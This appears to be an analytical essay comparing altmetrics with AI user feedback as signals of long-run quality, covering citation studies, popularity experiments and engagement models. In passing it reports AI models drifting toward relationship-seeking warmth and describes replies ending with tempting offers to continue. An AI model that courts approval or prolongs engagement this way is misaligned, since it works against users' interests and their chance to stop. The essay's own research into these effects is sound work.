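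A result about a retired model is still useful if the link between signals and outcomes carries over to its successors, but that link can weaken. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on how long patients lived without their disease worsening once explained 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival. In a later analysis, after more follow-on treatments had become available, the figure was 46%. A developer could check for this kind of change by starting a new, smaller follow-up group with every major release. Each group's results would come too late to inform the decision about its own release, but in time to show whether the signals used for the next one still predict long-run outcomes.

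## Where does the comparison between AI feedback and altmetrics fail?

The comparison fails mainly because the outcomes of AI answers are harder to observe. Anyone with a citation database can count a paper's citations, but most consequences of an AI answer are private, and the user may never learn that the answer was wrong. Developers also retrain models on users' reactions, which can change how those reactions relate to outcomes. AI feedback does have one advantage over altmetrics, because a thumbs-up can't make an answer correct, whereas publicity can bring a paper citations. Altmetrics research mostly offers methods for studying AI feedback, along with the finding that a signal predicts best when it resembles the outcome.

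### Signals close to use

Saving a paper predicts citations better than tweeting about it does, and more consistently across fields. *Tweets vs. Mendeley readers* (Haustein, Larivière and colleagues, 2014) compared the two signals for biomedical papers from 2011. The number of Mendeley users who saved a paper correlated positively with its citations in all 119 specialties, while the number of tweets correlated negatively in 14.

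This suggests that signals close to actual use generally predict better than expressions of liking. For AI, that would mean trusting copied text or retained code more than a thumbs-up.

The AI evidence for this rule is thin and mixed. A four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some support. The warm chatbots' early lead in engagement faded, while the difference in helpfulness ratings stayed about the same, so early judgments of usefulness predicted later ones better than early judgments of appeal did. But helpfulness ratings can also change over time. Ratings of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to conversations about politics, or about five points over the month.

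Other results go against the rule. In GitHub's survey, accepting a suggestion was a better predictor of how productive developers felt than keeping the code. In the UK trial of personal advice, three quarters of people followed the advice, which is about as close to use as a signal can get, but their wellbeing did not measurably improve.

The rule probably works for papers because a citation is itself a use of the paper. But people can use an AI output without benefiting from it, as when they copy a wrong answer. A narrower rule fits the evidence better, which is that a signal best predicts the outcomes it most resembles. Whether code survives its first day should help predict whether it survives a year, and a thumbs-up should help predict later satisfaction, but neither is much help in judging whether a medical claim is true. A proper test would compare how well copying, accepting and thumbs-up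 ratings predict the same long-run outcome for the same users.

### Tweeters, citers and users

Most people who tweet about a paper never cite it. *Do you cite what you tweet?* (Hare, MacKnight and colleagues, 2024) examined about 7.1 million tweets that researchers posted about papers between 2017 and 2019. Researchers cited the paper they tweeted 33.5% of the time when it came from their own institution, 17.3% when it came from their own country, and only 4.3% when it had no such tie. They were also more likely to cite papers they had written themselves, so some of the link between tweeting and citing comes from researchers promoting and then citing their own work. The citation data end in May 2022, so they exclude later citations.

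These figures cover only tweets by researchers. Individual academics write about 22% of tweets about papers, according to the pooled estimate in *Who are tweeting about academic publications?*. Even if they cited a third of the papers they tweeted, only about 7% of tweets would come from someone who cites the paper. If they cited papers at the rate found for those they have no tie to, the share would be about 1%.

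The person who rates an AI answer is usually the person affected by it. A developer can therefore link someone's thumbs-up to that same person's exam mark or later regret, whereas most altmetrics studies can link only a paper's total tweets to its total citations. In principle, this makes AI feedback easier to validate than altmetrics.

Self-reported outcomes create a problem that mostly doesn't arise with tweets, because the same optimism or false belief can raise both the rating and the reported outcome. This may have happened with the misled Claude users who gave good ratings. Thumbs-up ratings could then correlate strongly with self-reported benefit even if the assistant didn't help users.

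An AI output sometimes affects someone other than the user, such as a colleague who has to maintain the code or a partner who receives a message the assistant drafted. These people never see the rating buttons, and their experience can differ sharply from the user's.

### Users who cannot judge the answer

Researchers cite a paper after doing a whole study, while tweeting about it takes only a short message (LSE, 2017). Researchers who cite a paper usually know the field and have had months to think. An AI user can click thumbs-up within seconds, and may have asked the question because they did not know the answer.

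Ratings are more informative when users can spot more of the errors. Suppose 80% of an assistant's factual answers are right, and users give a thumbs-up to every answer in which they notice no error. If they notice three quarters of the errors, 94% of the answers with a thumbs-up are right. If they notice only a quarter, 84% are right, which is only slightly higher than the 80% for all answers.

Ratings are therefore most informative when they come from people who could have checked the answer themselves, or when the result is quickly obvious, as when a program won't run. An AI developer could give those ratings more weight, but would still learn little about the quality of answers to the questions on which people most need help.

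Researchers' expertise and time don't make citations reliable either. They have cited some findings heavily even after attempts to replicate them failed. But researchers can in principle examine the evidence before citing a paper, while many users of an assistant have only the answer.

### Public citations and private results

A citation database gives every paper it covers a count, even if that count is zero. When an assistant's user never reports back, there is no count, and the answer may as easily have succeeded as failed. Citation counts in effect treat a lack of citations as failure, and treating missing feedback the same way would penalise good answers along with bad ones.

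Public records also let outsiders check a result. Davis could recount the citations in the thoracic surgery trial after its team refused to share the data. Outsiders have no such records for checking how many of the edits made by Cursor's coding agent lasted.

More openness from companies would solve only part of this. Researchers could pool 111 studies of altmetrics because nearly all of them used citations as the outcome. If every AI company published its correlations, one might use two-week retention as the outcome, another the survival of code, and a third exam marks, so their average would mean very little. There may never be a single agreed outcome, because people want different things from an assistant.

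Agreement within one kind of task is more realistic, especially in coding and learning, where project records and exams already exist.

### Fixed papers and changing models

Developers retrain assistants on users' ratings, whereas tweets about a published paper don't change the paper. Last year's correlation between ratings and long-run quality may therefore describe a model that has since been replaced, and training on the ratings may itself have weakened the correlation.

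The contrast is weaker for an author's next paper. Gautheron (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, found that popularity feedback affected what participants in an experiment created as well as what they chose. They made less disruptive changes and were more likely to extend existing visual patterns. Researchers who watch their citation counts may also become more cautious.

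AI models may have drifted towards what people like at first. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the trial's warmth scale, the median 2025 model was a little over halfway from the test model's default to the setting that participants found most appealing. We would expect this if developers train on first impressions, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

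### One paper, many readers

Hundreds of people may save the same paper, so its reader count combines many judgments of one text. Usually only one person reads a particular AI response, and that person probably doesn't rate it, so developers have to combine ratings of different responses, which they can group by conversation, user or model version.

A link between feedback and quality at one level, such as across users, may not hold at another, such as across versions of an assistant. Suppose experienced users give a thumbs-up to 4% of responses and solve 80% of their problems, while new users give a thumbs-up to 2% and solve 50%. Users who give more thumbs-up then solve more of their problems. But if users in both groups give a thumbs-up regardless of whether the response worked, a version of the assistant could get more of them without solving more problems.

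The test should therefore match the decision. For instance, a developer who wants to flag bad answers needs evidence about individual responses. That evidence is harder to get because each rating reflects one person's mood and standards.

### When popularity creates success

Popularity can also create some of the success it seems to predict. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and it is one reason well-cited papers attract more citations.

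In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the effect with 14,341 participants, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. A second group also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group.

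A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently, so quality alone did not decide success. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent choosers. Both effects were larger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well, badly or anywhere in between.

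Nobody can rerun a paper's publication to see how many citations it would have received with less early attention. A correlation between early attention and citations may therefore partly reflect citations that the attention produced.

A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), showed people the songs' popularity in reverse, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The best songs eventually recovered, but the deception weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

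However, van de Rijt (2019) uses a simple example in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* to argue that such errors may not last. Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse of two options on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If people in the next group give equal weight to their own taste and the first group's choices, 55% of them choose it. The worse option's overall share falls to 75%, so it influences the next group less, and the process continues until the better option leads. When van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies, including the music experiments, the better options were gaining share in every study. In a new experiment that ran for longer, the better option won every trial.

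This is a good reason not to attribute every highly cited paper's success to luck. But it depends on people being able to see the unpopular options and having some sense of their quality. No researcher can look at every new paper, so a good one that nobody notices may never get the chance to recover.

Checking AI answers against the facts largely avoids this problem. Most users never see how others rated a response, and ratings don't change whether a date in it is correct. If ratings of a fixed model matched expert checks, a developer could rule out that the ratings had caused the accuracy. Retention data wouldn't allow the same conclusion about quality, because people can return out of habit.

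### Consuming more of what we value less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how engagement can rise while people benefit less. They compare the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more, or may be hoping the host will move it out of reach, but a host who takes eating as proof of enjoyment will refill it.

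In the model, a person goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Their reflective side decides whether to open the platform and gets an average value of *v* from each item. After each item, it remains interested with probability *q*. Their impulsive side wants one more item with probability *p*, and when it does, the person carries on without thinking. The time each item takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. On average:

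items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value of a session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wants. The second covers the extra items, which take time but bring no benefit. The person visits only if the net value is positive. The table shows the results for *q* = 0.8, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1 as the content becomes harder to stop using.

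| Chance that the impulsive side continues (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (stops visiting) | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would think its platform was improving until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, sessions are longest when they are worth nothing to the user. Even a company that wants to help users can make this mistake, because good content also lengthens sessions. If *p* stayed at 0 and *q* rose to 0.846, sessions would again average 6.5 items, but their net value would rise to about 3.25.

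The model describes feeds, but an assistant's user has to write the next message, which gives them a chance to reflect and stop. Ending every reply with a tempting offer to do more would weaken that safeguard.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because in their model users decide reflectively whether to visit. This favors retention over session length, but the argument fails if people also open the app out of habit or attachment.

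The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests this could happen. After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold ones, even though the warm versions had lost much of their appeal. A single conversation had no clear effect a month later.

The researchers also classified participants by whether they had come to like the AI more or less, and whether they had become more or less sad when conversations ended. In 23% of people, sadness rose while liking fell. Unrelated random changes would put about a quarter of people in this group, so the comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. But the participants had agreed to talk to the AI every weekday, so the trial can't show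 whether they would have come back without being asked.

Developers can test for impulsive use directly. Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. Another test is to insert a break, since people who were continuing on impulse are more likely to leave at that point than people who still want something. Both tests would be easy to try on an assistant.

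### What to keep from altmetrics

| | Research papers | AI assistants | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the signal | Mostly people who will not cite the paper | Usually the person who lives with the result | One person's signal and outcome can be linked, but self-reports may share the same error |
| Ability to judge | Citers usually know the field | Users often ask because they don't know | Ratings can miss factual errors |
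| Outcome | Public citation counts | Varied and mostly private results | There is no standard outcome to test against |
| After the signal | The paper stays fixed | Developers retrain the model | Old correlations may stop holding |
| Unit | One paper with many readers | A response, conversation, user or version | The test has to match the decision |
| Can the signal create the outcome? | Yes, through visibility | It can't create accuracy, but habit can create return visits | Accuracy is a safer outcome than retention |

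Because of these differences, correlations from altmetrics can't be used as estimates for AI. For example, a correlation of 0.5 for Mendeley readers is no reason to expect 0.5 for copied answers. The methods are still useful, because altmetrics researchers have already made, and sometimes fixed, mistakes that AI developers could easily repeat.

One mistake was to count the signal and the outcome at the same time. Surveying people about an answer after they have seen how things turned out repeats this mistake, because it can't show whether an earlier rating would have predicted the outcome.

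Comparing a signal with information available on the first day is also useful. Early reader counts looked less impressive once researchers compared them with the journal's average citation rate. For an assistant, the equivalent baseline might be the topic of the question and an automated score for the answer. A thumbs-up is worth collecting for prediction only if it improves on what that baseline already predicts.

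Altmetrics also shows the danger of choosing an outcome because it is easy to count, as retention is for AI companies.

More recent work by Hare and colleagues shows why it helps to study individual acts instead of totals. Researchers who tweeted many papers were less likely to cite the ones they tweeted, so a simple tweet count gives the most weight to the people whose tweets are least likely to lead to a citation. Users who rate nearly everything may distort thumbs-up counts in the same way. A developer could check this by comparing how well thumbs-up from frequent and occasional raters predict the same later outcome.
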